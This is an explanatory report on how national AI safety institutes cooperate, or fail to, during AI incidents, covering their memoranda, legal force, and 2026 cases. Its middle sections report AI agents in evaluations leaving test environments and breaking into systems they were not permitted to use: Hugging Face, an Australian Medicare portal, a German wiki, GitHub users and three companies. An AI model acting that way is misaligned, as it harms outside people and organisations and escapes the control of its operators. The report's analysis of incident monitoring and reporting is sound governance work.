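# Binding and non-binding cooperation among national AI safety institutes during incidents

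## National AI safety institutes, their agreements, and what makes an agreement binding

National AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Japan followed in February 2024, and during that year the European Union, Singapore, Canada, France and South Korea founded, designated or announced something similar. The institutes' names vary, and some have changed. The British body is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institutes work together through memoranda of understanding (MoUs), which are written statements of how governments intend to cooperate, and through an international network with ten members.

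Most of this cooperation concerns routine work, such as agreeing on how to measure what a model can do. Incidents require other kinds of cooperation. If an AI system from one country breaks into computers in another, the second country's government needs to hear about it quickly, may need outside specialists or access to the model, and will have to cover the costs of the damage. Whether any other government is obliged to warn, help or compensate it depends on what the governments promised beforehand and on the legal form of the promise.

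### What the institutes do

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as a distinct type of technical government body, with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no regulatory powers. Their central activity is safety evaluation, which tests how a model behaves on tasks related to a particular danger, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also do research, work on standards, and stay in contact with companies and one another.

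The institutes had unequal resources from the start. Araujo and colleagues put the British institute's funding at around £100 million until 2030, and the American institute's at $10 million for 2024–25, with about a dozen staff. In October 2026, NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* still described the British institute as the best-funded agency regularly evaluating powerful models. Most of the companies whose models it tests are American, so during an incident the developer may well be in one country and the most experienced government testers in another.

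### From safety to measurement

The Network grew out of the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where ten countries and the European Union declared that they wanted such a network. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul text but did not become members, while Kenya joined without having signed, as the Washington think tank CSIS noted in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Since the founding meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, the members have been Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, though Araujo and colleagues found a Chinese AI safety network in 2024 that had weak links to the government and no public news of its activities.

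In December 2025, after meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, the American government had already renamed its own AI Safety Institute in 2025, and a year later it removed "safety" from the name of the industry consortium it had set up alongside the institute.

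The Network's work had centred on testing from the beginning, and it changed less than the Network's name. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, which AISI, the British institute, summarised in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how evaluators should define what they are testing, choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full ability and log the results. More guidance is to follow, with particular attention to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

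In 2024, before the San Francisco meeting, *Safer together*, an essay by members of The Future Society, a policy organisation, suggested protocols for data-sharing, joint evaluations and emergency communication so that the Network could react quickly when an AI system failed. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 announcement includes anything similar.

### Treaties, memoranda and political commitments

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. A state that breaks a treaty commits a legal wrong against the other parties. A political commitment is a promise that a government makes without accepting a legal duty. Breaking it may damage trust and invite retaliation, but it gives the other side no legal claim.

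States usually record political commitments in a memorandum of understanding (MoU). Inner Temple Library's *FAQ Treaties* (2024), a guide from one of London's lawyers' associations, defines an MoU as an informal record of a non-binding arrangement on matters that states consider unsuitable for a treaty. The UK Parliament's procedural guide also classes commitments in MoUs as political, not legal.

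Whether an agreement is binding depends on what the governments intend, and diplomats signal that intention through vocabulary. *Australia's practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*, the Australian foreign ministry's guidance for officials, includes a table of paired terms. Parties to a treaty "shall" do something and "agree" on it, and the treaty "enters into force", whereas participants in a memorandum of understanding (MoU) "will" do something and "decide" on it, and the MoU "comes into effect". The ministry's treaty lawyers must clear every such text before signature, mainly to check that it contains no treaty language. Under the disputes clause in their model MoU, participants consult each other and do not take disputes to a tribunal or any other third party.

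In May 2026 a committee of the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, provisionally adopted a definition of a non-binding agreement: a written agreement that "as such" creates no rights or obligations and has no other binding effects under international law. Fife (2026), in *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee*, explained that the words "as such" leave room for indirect effects. For example, a non-binding agreement may help to show how states interpret a treaty that does bind them, and it may have binding effects in a participant's domestic law. The definition also covers agreements by government agencies, so it would include a memorandum that two institutes sign themselves. The Commission has left the extent of the indirect effects to later sessions.

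The form of an agreement also affects whether outsiders can learn of it. Britain does not usually publish its MoUs and does not register them with the United Nations, according to Inner Temple Library. The Foreign Office keeps no list of them. Asked for one in May 2026, the minister Malhotra (2026), in *Treaties*, replied that any department may negotiate MoUs and may need to bring important ones to Parliament's attention. A third government harmed in an incident therefore cannot reliably find out what two other governments had promised to tell each other.

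### Legal force, precision and enforcement

The word "binding" often covers three properties that vary independently. Legal force is whether a duty exists in law. Precision is how exactly the text specifies who must do what, and by when. Enforcement is what happens to a government or company that fails to comply.

A treaty article that obliges its parties to "cooperate as appropriate" is legally binding but requires almost nothing, because hardly any conduct would breach it. The British–American memorandum of April 2024 includes a more specific plan, for at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. Anyone can check whether the test happened, but neither government has a legal right to it. Legal force also doesn't determine whether a commitment is enforced. Many treaties give no court jurisdiction over a breach, while a government can attach consequences to a promise that has no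 legal force. Britain does this with AI developers. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in August 2026 that ministers would consider regulation if the voluntary arrangements ceased to protect the public, as IBTimes UK reported in *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

In the first hours of an incident, an agreement's precision probably matters most, because an official who has a phone number, a deadline and a list of facts to pass on can act without asking a lawyer. Legal force starts to matter when compliance becomes expensive or embarrassing and a government looks for a reason to refuse.

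### What the agreements contain

The oldest agreement between institutes is the memorandum that Britain and the United States signed on 1 April 2024. The British government published a summary of it, not the text. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intend to develop a shared approach to evaluations, to explore exchanges of staff and to share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". A written statement to MPs two weeks later, the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), has the same list. Neither document covers incidents, cost or legal effect.

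Much of what an institute knows about an unreleased model comes from the developer, under a contract the two have negotiated. If that contract requires confidentiality, the institute could learn of a dangerous behaviour and still be unable to warn a partner institute without the company's consent.

A later memorandum between the same two governments is a better guide to how they draft such agreements, because its full text is public. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and Britain, signed in September 2025 as the "Technology Prosperity Deal", covers nuclear energy and quantum computing as well as AI. One paragraph deals with the partnership between CAISI and the British institute, which are to work towards best practices in measurement, improve their understanding of the most advanced models and exchange staff. The closing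 provisions exclude any legally binding obligation and any commitment to spend money. Either government may leave, with 180 days' notice if the two cannot agree on a date.

That notice period offered little protection. The Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) reports that the US government suspended the deal in December 2025 after pressing for concessions in unrelated areas of trade. China Daily's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025) lists the complaints as digital regulation, food standards and rules on industrial goods. The US invoked Section III of the memorandum, which makes the deal operative only alongside progress on a separate trade agreement. It did not have to give notice because it was not leaving the deal. Nothing suggests that the institutes stopped talking to each other, but the episode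 shows that an unrelated dispute can put a technical partnership at risk when one package covers both.

The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published in full, led to the Network. Its signatories listed steps that cooperation "may include". Two of them bear on incidents: sharing information about models and their risks "as appropriate", and monitoring AI harms and safety incidents. This is the closest any published text comes to covering cooperation during incidents, but it falls well short. Monitoring incidents means keeping count of them, and does not commit a government to telling another about one. The statement also has no provision on who bears costs. Its title and verbs ("we intend", "we affirm") show that it is not legally binding.

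Six months later, the members adopted a mission statement with four priorities: research, testing, guidance, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Each is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". For instance, members may share results from domestic evaluations "as appropriate", so each decides for itself when to do so. The statement no longer mentions incidents, even as something to monitor, and has no terms on cost.

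Britain and Australia signed their memorandum on 25 May 2026. The text is not public, but Australia released an outline, the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), and Britain a press release, the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The two countries aim to share information on emerging capabilities and risks, do joint research and support the Network. The British press release adds possible staff exchanges. Neither document mentions incidents, money or legal status. If Australian officials followed their ministry's guidance, treaty lawyers cleared the text and it creates no legal duty. Australia was still setting up its institute when it signed. Its 2026 memorandum with Canada is also public only in outline. The Australian Government's *Australia and Canada agree to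 strengthen cooperation on AI safety* describes a similar mix of information exchange, joint research and support for common guidelines.

Under the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), the British institute was to share its priority access to a national computing facility with its Canadian counterpart for their joint research. This is the only case in these texts of one institute giving another a specific, scarce resource. The two governments also undertook to work towards an MoU.

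Britain and Canada renewed their partnership in October 2026, and again only an announcement is public. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the governments promise regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and emerging risks, and say they will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The list of joint work no longer includes computing. Sensitive reporting may now go through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. This could be the most useful provision for an incident in any of the bilateral agreements, since such channels already carry classified material. However, the Five Eyes excludes Japan, France, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the European Union, six of the Network's ten members. The announcement has no terms on when either side must report, who pays, or what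 legal effect the partnership has.

None of these documents defines an incident. None therefore has a trigger, the event that would bring an obligation into effect.

### Legal power over developers

An institute can share only the information it has, and the company that built or ran an AI system holds most of the information about an incident. Among the Network's members, the European Union has the clearest legal authority over these companies. Its representative, the European Commission's AI Office, is a regulator. Araujo and colleagues stressed that the office's mandate covers the EU's whole AI market and is much stronger than that of the British, American or Japanese institute. The EU's AI Act required the office to draw up codes of practice for how developers of the most advanced models identify, manage and report systemic risks. CSIS pointed out that almost all of these developers are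 American.

The British institute depends on companies' consent. It receives models before their release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The government has also signed memoranda with individual companies. Among these, the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* runs for 36 months, and its *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* includes plans for a new programme for sharing technical information. Both contain the phrase "voluntary, not legally binding". Voluntary access can be wide, and Narayan said in August 2026 that no other country outside the United States had access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. It is also easy to interrupt, and the following month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI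 and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers.

The American institute had no regulatory powers either when Araujo and colleagues surveyed it, and the US government has since continued to rely on companies' promises. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety measures. The accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

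Britain may move somewhat closer to the European position. In October 2026 Narayan announced amendments to a pending cyber security bill that would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses and allow for their review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Many details are undecided, including which organisations would have to report.

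Even a strict domestic law of this sort would impose duties on companies towards their regulator without giving the regulator any duties to other countries. The Commission could have full legal power to obtain the facts of an incident from a developer, yet have no duty to share them with the government of Kenya. An international agreement would have to create that duty.

### The burdens an incident creates

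CSIS observed in 2024 that even routine collaboration takes staff time, capacity and possibly money. An incident adds different burdens, and they do not all fall on the same government. The home state, where the developer or operator is based, is usually best placed to give warning and to have the system shut down. The affected state, where the harm occurs, has to clean up. Narayan addressed both burdens in his October speech. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that the British government will examine how to contain incidents involving AI agents and how to support the people they affect.

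The table separates seven burdens and sets against each what the institutes' published texts and summaries offer.

| Burden | What it involves | What the institutes' agreements offer |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Telling affected states what happened, which system was involved and whether it is still active | General information sharing; "monitoring" of incidents in the Seoul Statement; no duty to notify and no deadline |
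| Staff | Lending specialists who can investigate | Exchanges and secondments for routine work; no emergency deployment |
| Computing | Supplying machines to rerun the model and reproduce its behaviour | Shared British computing for joint research with Canada (2024) |
| Model access | Getting the model, its logs and its safeguards into investigators' hands | No provision for incidents; access depends on developers' consent or on domestic law |
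| Containment | Shutting down or isolating the system and blocking its accounts | No provision |
| Repair | Restoring damaged systems and closing the flaws the AI system used | No provision |
| Compensation | Paying people, companies and public bodies for their losses | No provision; the 2025 British–American text excludes any commitment of funds |

These burdens fall to different parties. Governments have their own staff and computing, which they can lend on their own authority. A private company controls model access and much of containment, so a state needs some power over that company before promising them to another state. Repair and compensation require money, which almost anyone can provide. This makes it easiest to write a sharing key (a formula fixing each party's portion of the cost) for these two burdens, but also hardest to get parties to sign one.

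## Two AI agent breaches in 2026: a British government test and an Australian health portal

In the summer of 2026, governments had to handle two incidents of a kind the institutes' agreements do not cover. In July, AI agents run by AISI, the British institute, acted against real people and organisations on the internet during a cyber test. A month earlier, an agent that OpenAI was running in an internal evaluation had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, without permission. In both cases, the agents were trying to complete a task their operators had set, but used means the operators had not intended.

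The British–Australian memorandum was less than four weeks old when the agent entered the portal. Whether the memorandum made any difference depends on who learned of each incident, when, and from whom.

### The Hugging Face breach

Both incidents came to light around the time of a larger one. On 21 July OpenAI reported that one of its agents had left a closed test environment and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models. The law firm Sparke Helmore used the case to examine how Australia's criminal and privacy laws might apply to intrusions by AI. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber and signals intelligence agency, published a notice on the security risks of AI agents, apparently in response to the same breach. The directorate did not yet know that OpenAI's agent had entered the Medicare portal five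 weeks before the notice.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched its records for "misaligned model activity" and found the Medicare incident, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, later told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites, as Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports. Australia had no way to check either company's search, so what it could learn depended on which records the developers examined and what they chose to report.

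### The British test

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran the comparison 122 times on seven models. It had deliberately connected the agents to the open internet and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block cyber misuse, to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real targets. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. These figures are not a reliable measure of how often the models misbehave, because most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

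The activity began on 25 July and continued unnoticed until the morning of 28 July, when the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and it acknowledged that such monitoring could have caught the behaviour sooner. The evaluation team began examining the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, and within about an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models, and over the following hours and days they reviewed all 122 runs.

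AISI published its report on 4 August, a week after the alert. Before publishing, it told GitHub, the software-sharing platform on which the agents had acted. The two organisations removed what the agents had left there and informed the users the agents had approached. AISI also contacted "other affected parties", which it does not name. It was investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI and intended to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review the incident. The report gives no dates for these contacts and mentions no foreign government or institute. AISI resumed most of its testing on 1 October.

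The institute could contain the incident within an hour because it ran the agents, controlled the machines and held the logs. It did not need permission from any developer or help from any other government.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but conceded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because individuals were vigilant. In its technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), AISI qualified this finding with "to the best of our knowledge". AISI does not say where the people targeted by the agents live. If it had been required to notify every affected state, it would first have had to identify those states, probably with GitHub's help.

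### The Medicare portal

The Australian breach took much longer to become public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled in parliament on 23 November. The table below follows that account, except for the entry on the cyber security centre, which comes from Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). It uses Australian Eastern Standard Time. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, so some reports give the earlier date.

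| Date (2026) | Who knew, and how | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent enters the portal; neither OpenAI nor the Australian government notices | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing past runs | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's cyber team finds the email in a daily check | 84 |
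| 14 September | The team starts to verify it; the agency's security chief alerts other executives there | 87 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability; the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Signals Directorate, learns of it | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

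OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company then took 29 days to tell anyone in Australia, and that it attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, because a premature warning might have been wrong about which system the agent had entered. But OpenAI's eventual email offered a further briefing and supporting evidence, and the company could have made the same offer in August with a provisional warning.

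OpenAI's choice of channel added to the delay. The mailbox is for security researchers to report flaws in the agency's systems, and staff check it once a day. OpenAI's message concerned a "security vulnerability" and said its review had found no evidence that patient records were accessed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), Guardian Australia found that the company had used AI to help write the message. OpenAI may have had a more direct route. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a digest of other outlets' reporting, notes that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived.

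Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, then handled the message much as it might have handled a researcher's tip. Its staff spent two working days and the weekend between them checking whether the flaw was real. That was sensible for a tip-off, but the email also meant that a foreign company's system had already been inside a government server, which was a reason to call the cyber agency immediately. Australia's national audit office (ANAO) had found in 2024 that Services Australia's management of cyber incidents was only partly effective.

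The tabled messages also show that government staff feared OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready to. The company had no obligation to coordinate its announcement with them.

The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and Marles called the impact "relatively minor". He also said in September that OpenAI's models had visited three other Australian government sites, but that these contacts appeared normal and involved only public information. OpenAI later took no more than 48 hours to inform the government of New South Wales about a separate case of unauthorised access. According to Infobae, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary committee in October that the company now watched its models in real time during tests and that an alarm had made the faster notice possible. A live alarm leaves much less to reconstruct than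 a search through old records, so this case is not entirely comparable with the 29 days in August and September. Still, it suggests that the company can notify a government within two days when it has prepared to do so.

Australian agencies handled most of the response. Analysts at Services Australia worked overnight to verify the flaw and secure the portal, the Signals Directorate assisted a forensic investigation, and Gallagher asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected government site. OpenAI voluntarily supplied technical information.

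### What the institutes told one another

The public record does not show whether Britain's AISI, America's CAISI and the Australian institute exchanged information about either incident. AISI names companies and METR in its report, but no government partner. Bot Mutiny reproduces the Australian government's list of the bodies that took part in its review, all of which are Australian agencies.

The two countries may have shared information without any public record. Institutes have little reason to publish their messages, and the Signals Directorate could have used the Five Eyes intelligence channels from 15 September. But such an exchange would have been between cyber agencies, and Australia's AI Safety Institute, AISI's natural counterpart under the memorandum, did not hear about the breach of its own government's portal until four days later.

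In late July AISI had information that partner institutes could have used. It described open internet access and disabled filters as common practice in evaluations of advanced models, so any institute testing with the same settings ran a similar risk in the week between the alert and the report. A short private warning on 28 July would have let partners suspend such tests. AISI may have sent one, but it has not said so.

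The two cases also overlapped. On 4 August AISI wrote that it was working closely with OpenAI on the British incident, and about a week later OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach. AISI was therefore in regular contact with the one company that knew what had happened in Australia. It is unknown whether OpenAI told AISI about the breach. If OpenAI did, AISI had no published duty to tell Australia, and its terms with the company could have forbidden it from doing so.

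No known action by either government in August and September breached the memorandum's published terms. Those terms are so loose that the same actions would have complied even if the memorandum had been legally binding.

### Which delays an agreement could have shortened

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the Medicare breach, and Australia's institute learned of the breach nine days later, on day 92. The government bears some responsibility for the first 83 days because its own systems failed to detect the intrusion, and Albanese said the investigation would look into why. Because most of the delay came before the email, an agreement among institutes can achieve only a limited amount on its own.

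No safety institute could have acted on the breach in the 54 days before OpenAI found it, because no government knew about it. Only better monitoring by OpenAI or Services Australia could have revealed it earlier. For a similar reason, AISI's agents acted unnoticed for three days, and AISI has since begun adding real-time monitoring to its evaluations.

During the 29 days after OpenAI learned of the breach, an agreement between institutes would have helped only if OpenAI had told one of them. American law did not require the company to tell CAISI or anyone else, according to Fortune (2026). After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said it refused to answer. An institute with a good working relationship with the company might have learned more, particularly in a confidential conversation,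 but it would also have needed the right to pass the information to Australia.

A modest arrangement would have made the most difference during the nine days within the Australian government. If the institutes had kept a list of duty officers available around the clock and given it to the developers whose models they test, OpenAI could have contacted one of those officers instead of a public mailbox. An institute official would probably have recognised the email as a report of an AI incident and passed it straight to the cyber agency. Such a list needs no treaty, but it only works if companies use it, and companies are not parties to agreements between institutes.

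In the British case, the government controlled the whole week between alert and publication. AISI had the facts and judged them fit to publish a few days later, so company secrecy is unlikely to have been a lasting obstacle to telling partners. A rule requiring any member to warn the others within, say, 24 hours of suspending a test for safety reasons would have cut a possible seven-day wait to one day.

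### Australia's review and its plans for legislation

The Australian government commissioned a rapid review in September. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran it with the national cyber coordinator, the Office of AI, the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, whose own response was under review. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations. The government has not released the report or its findings, so its conclusions about who was at fault, and whether any foreign partner helped, remain unknown.

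Some coverage made the recommendations sound firmer than they are. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* opens with the news that Australia will require companies to report immediately when their models go rogue. The third recommendation, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Ministers have since committed to a reporting duty, which they plan to include in AI legislation next year, but they have not said how quickly companies would have to report.

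The European Union's AI Act sets reporting deadlines of 15 days for serious incidents and two days for the most severe, according to Fortune. If Australia had had a 15-day limit, counted from OpenAI's discovery of the breach on 12 August, the notice would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before the email. With a two-day limit, it would have been due on 14 August, almost four weeks before the email. Neither limit would have shortened the time before OpenAI noticed the breach.

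The fourth recommendation, also aimed at reducing this delay, is that the government explore protections for developers that promptly report incidents and near misses. These would be modelled on existing "limited use" rules, which restrict what Australian authorities may do with information that a company gives them about a cyber incident. A company that fears prosecution has a reason to spend weeks consulting its lawyers before reporting. The eighth recommendation could increase that fear, since it calls for officials to consider criminal penalties, including an offence of failing to prevent harm by a model the company developed. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, favoured criminal liability for the heads of AI companies, arguing that it is almost impossible to set fines large enough to hurt them. The two recommendations are compatible if the rules protect only companies that report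 promptly, but the government has yet to draft them.

The government did not bring a case over the Medicare breach itself. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws.

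Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a dedicated regulator with the power to impose "significant penalties". The AI Safety Institute will remain a technical body and supply the regulator with expertise on advanced models, according to Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026). Australia is therefore likely to have an institute without powers of its own working beside a regulator that has them, which would give the country more to share with foreign partners than it has now.

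The government listed six obligations that it is considering for AI companies:

- maintaining security controls throughout development and deployment
- identifying and managing serious risks
- notifying the Australian government rapidly of incidents
- allowing independent evaluation of models
- publishing safety and security frameworks
- keeping up with revised standards

None of them would make a company pay for investigating or repairing a system its agent had entered. None would require the company or the Australian government to warn another country. Arab 48 also lists closer cooperation with international partners among the government's aims but does not say what form that cooperation would take.

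The recommendations also address the government's own nine days. Agencies are to receive clearer instructions on reporting and escalating cyber incidents, and on disconnecting systems that do not need to be online. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, published before the breach, pointed out that AI incidents fit none of the hazards listed in the national crisis framework and urged the government to rehearse for them in its national exercises. Joint exercises with partner institutes would be a natural extension, as they would show whether the institutes respond when contacted.

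### The European Commission's investigations

The European Commission heard about the July breaches sooner than Australia heard about its own. On 31 July Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of the incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission's enforcement powers over the most advanced models were due to begin two days later. The early notice doesn't show that the prospect of fines influenced the companies, because both were about to publish the incidents anyway and could tell the Commission first with little effort.

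On 7 September the Commission also confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about a German wiki that the company's agents had taken over. It would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the European deadlines. On 10 September the company sent its email to a public mailbox at Services Australia instead of filing a formal report with a regulator, probably in part because Australia had no comparable authority entitled to receive one.

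In October the Commission's AI Office, on the advice of its panel of scientific experts, sent both companies requests for information about their security, external evaluation and monitoring. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* called this an investigation, but the Commission has not yet opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, cites people familiar with the matter who expect the Commission to do so in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only the requests and said that officials were assessing the replies. If the Commission opens proceedings and finds against the companies, it can fine them up to 3% of yearly sales.

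Whether the EU's AI Act applies is open to dispute. Some lawyers hold that it covers only models already on the market, and it contains exemptions for research. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules do not apply while a model is in testing, but do apply once it leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. According to Bloomberg, the Commission could also treat the breaches as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Either case would probably cause friction with Washington, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

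The October requests asked, among other things, whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. Commission officials had been in contact with both companies since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July. More than two months after that disclosure, the regulator with the strongest legal powers of any Network member was still trying to establish whether any EU organisations had been affected.

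## The American hold on British model testing, September to October 2026

In September 2026, AISI lost early access to some American models. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. On 12 October, the British government announced that AISI was testing the latest models.

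The two governments were disputing access, not handling an incident together. The dispute still matters for incidents because investigators may need access to the model itself, and for most of the Network's members, an American company controls that model.

### American limits before September

Early access had already been useful to Britain. In April AISI tested the original Mythos model and found it "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any it had assessed before. The business secretary, Liz Kendall, passed this finding on in an open letter urging companies to prepare for attacks, as Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reports.

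In June the US government temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. A peer replied that President Trump had allowed Anthropic less than 90 minutes, apparently to comply with the restrictions. So by the summer Britain knew that Washington could cut off foreign users almost without notice.

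### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards than Anthropic's general products. Anthropic offered it only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives large technology companies a head start in finding and fixing flaws in their software. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the company's announcement, which limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and said Anthropic was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

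AISI had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. A year earlier, the company had said it gave government researchers its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Bloomberg reported in Business Standard that Anthropic gave no explanation for the change. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

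The British government said little in public. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the matter at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September, and Andy Burnham answered that AI threatened national security but could also help to protect it. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* also includes a Cabinet Office statement that AISI had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, a week earlier.

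Parliament was already having trouble getting answers from the institute. On 7 September the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that a request for a meeting in July had gone unconfirmed until that week (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). In a letter to Byrne the same month, de Zoete acknowledged that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1. He noted that no other organisation outside the United States had it either, and said AISI was in "daily conversation" with Anthropic and other companies. Mint also quotes him arguing that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models that mark a jump in capability across the industry. His comparison with other foreign organisations was fair to Anthropic, but it also meant that Britain's partnership had earned it no better access to Mythos 5.1 than countries without one.

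Burnham was at the United Nations in New York on 22 September, proposing that AISI take a leading role in AI safety worldwide, and met Trump there. Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models the same day. Politico's report appeared two days later, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg on 25 September. The request had come from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cyber security policy. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official explained the order of testing by saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

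The second reason seems inconsistent with AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its release. American agencies may have finished with that model first, or the office may have applied the policy unevenly. Politico's report does not date the request, so it's also unclear whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 or came afterwards.

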